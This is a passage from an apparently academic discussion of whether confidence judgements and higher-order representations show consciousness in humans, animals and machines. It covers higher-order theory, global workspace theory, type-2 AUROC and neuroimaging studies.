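A signal that passed all these tests would be good evidence of a higher-order representation. It would be evidence of consciousness only if some higher-order theory were true and the representation were of the kind that theory requires. Global workspace theory, for example, does not require anything to represent the conscious state. Carruthers, who once defended a version of higher-order thought theory, now thinks that first-order contents in a global workspace are enough for consciousness. On these theories, we would learn little about whether an animal or machine is conscious by finding that it has a higher-order representation of a decision.

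Higher-order theorists also disagree about how closely confidence and consciousness are linked. Rosenthal (2019), in *Consciousness and confidence*, argues that confidence is a less reliable measure of conscious perception than people's own reports of what they saw. In unusual cases, confidence can occur even when perception is wholly unconscious. Morales and Lau agree that researchers should not equate the two, but defend confidence as a useful guide to conscious perception. People interpret "seeing something" in different ways, whereas "how likely are you to be right?" has a definite meaning, and experimenters can check the answers against accuracy. They can also train animals to give confidence judgements, which is much harder with reports of experience.

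Morales and Lau add that the two measures usually give similar results. For instance, ratings of visibility and confidence showed the same pattern in one experiment with masked images. They conclude that confidence tracks experience closely if researchers can rule out other sources of confidence.

This condition is difficult to satisfy, and a high type-2 AUROC is not enough. Suppose a person keeps their eyes closed but hears a cue before each trial. On half of the trials the cue indicates an answer that is 90% likely to be right, and on the other half one that is 60% likely. A person who follows the cue and reports these odds as their confidence will be right 75% of the time and have a type-2 AUROC of 0.70, without having seen anything. Keeping the cues and the stimulus the same would remove this source of confidence but would not show that the remaining confidence came from conscious perception.

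Brain imaging studies have a similar difficulty separating awareness from confidence. Mazor, Dijkstra and Fleming, in *Dissociating the Neural Correlates of Subjective Visibility from Those of Decision Confidence*, point out that people are usually more confident when reporting that a faint stimulus is present than when reporting that it is absent. Frontal and parietal activity that seems to reflect awareness might therefore reflect confidence, or both. The same caution applies to frontal confidence signals in rats and monkeys.

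Comstock (2019) argues that an animal that is metacognizing must be conscious of what it knows. This is hard to accept without further argument, because people in a tip-of-the-tongue state can be sure they know a name they cannot bring to mind. They can therefore assess a piece of knowledge without being conscious of its content.

Failing to find higher-order states in rats would not settle whether rats are conscious either. A first-order theorist could hold that a rat consciously smells an odour without representing its own smelling. Brown and colleagues regard consciousness in animals as an open question for higher-order theories. They suggest that some animals, especially primates, may have higher-order awareness of their perceptions and memories, while others may have more primitive forms of awareness that involve no higher-order representation, such as awareness of the state of their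 bodies.
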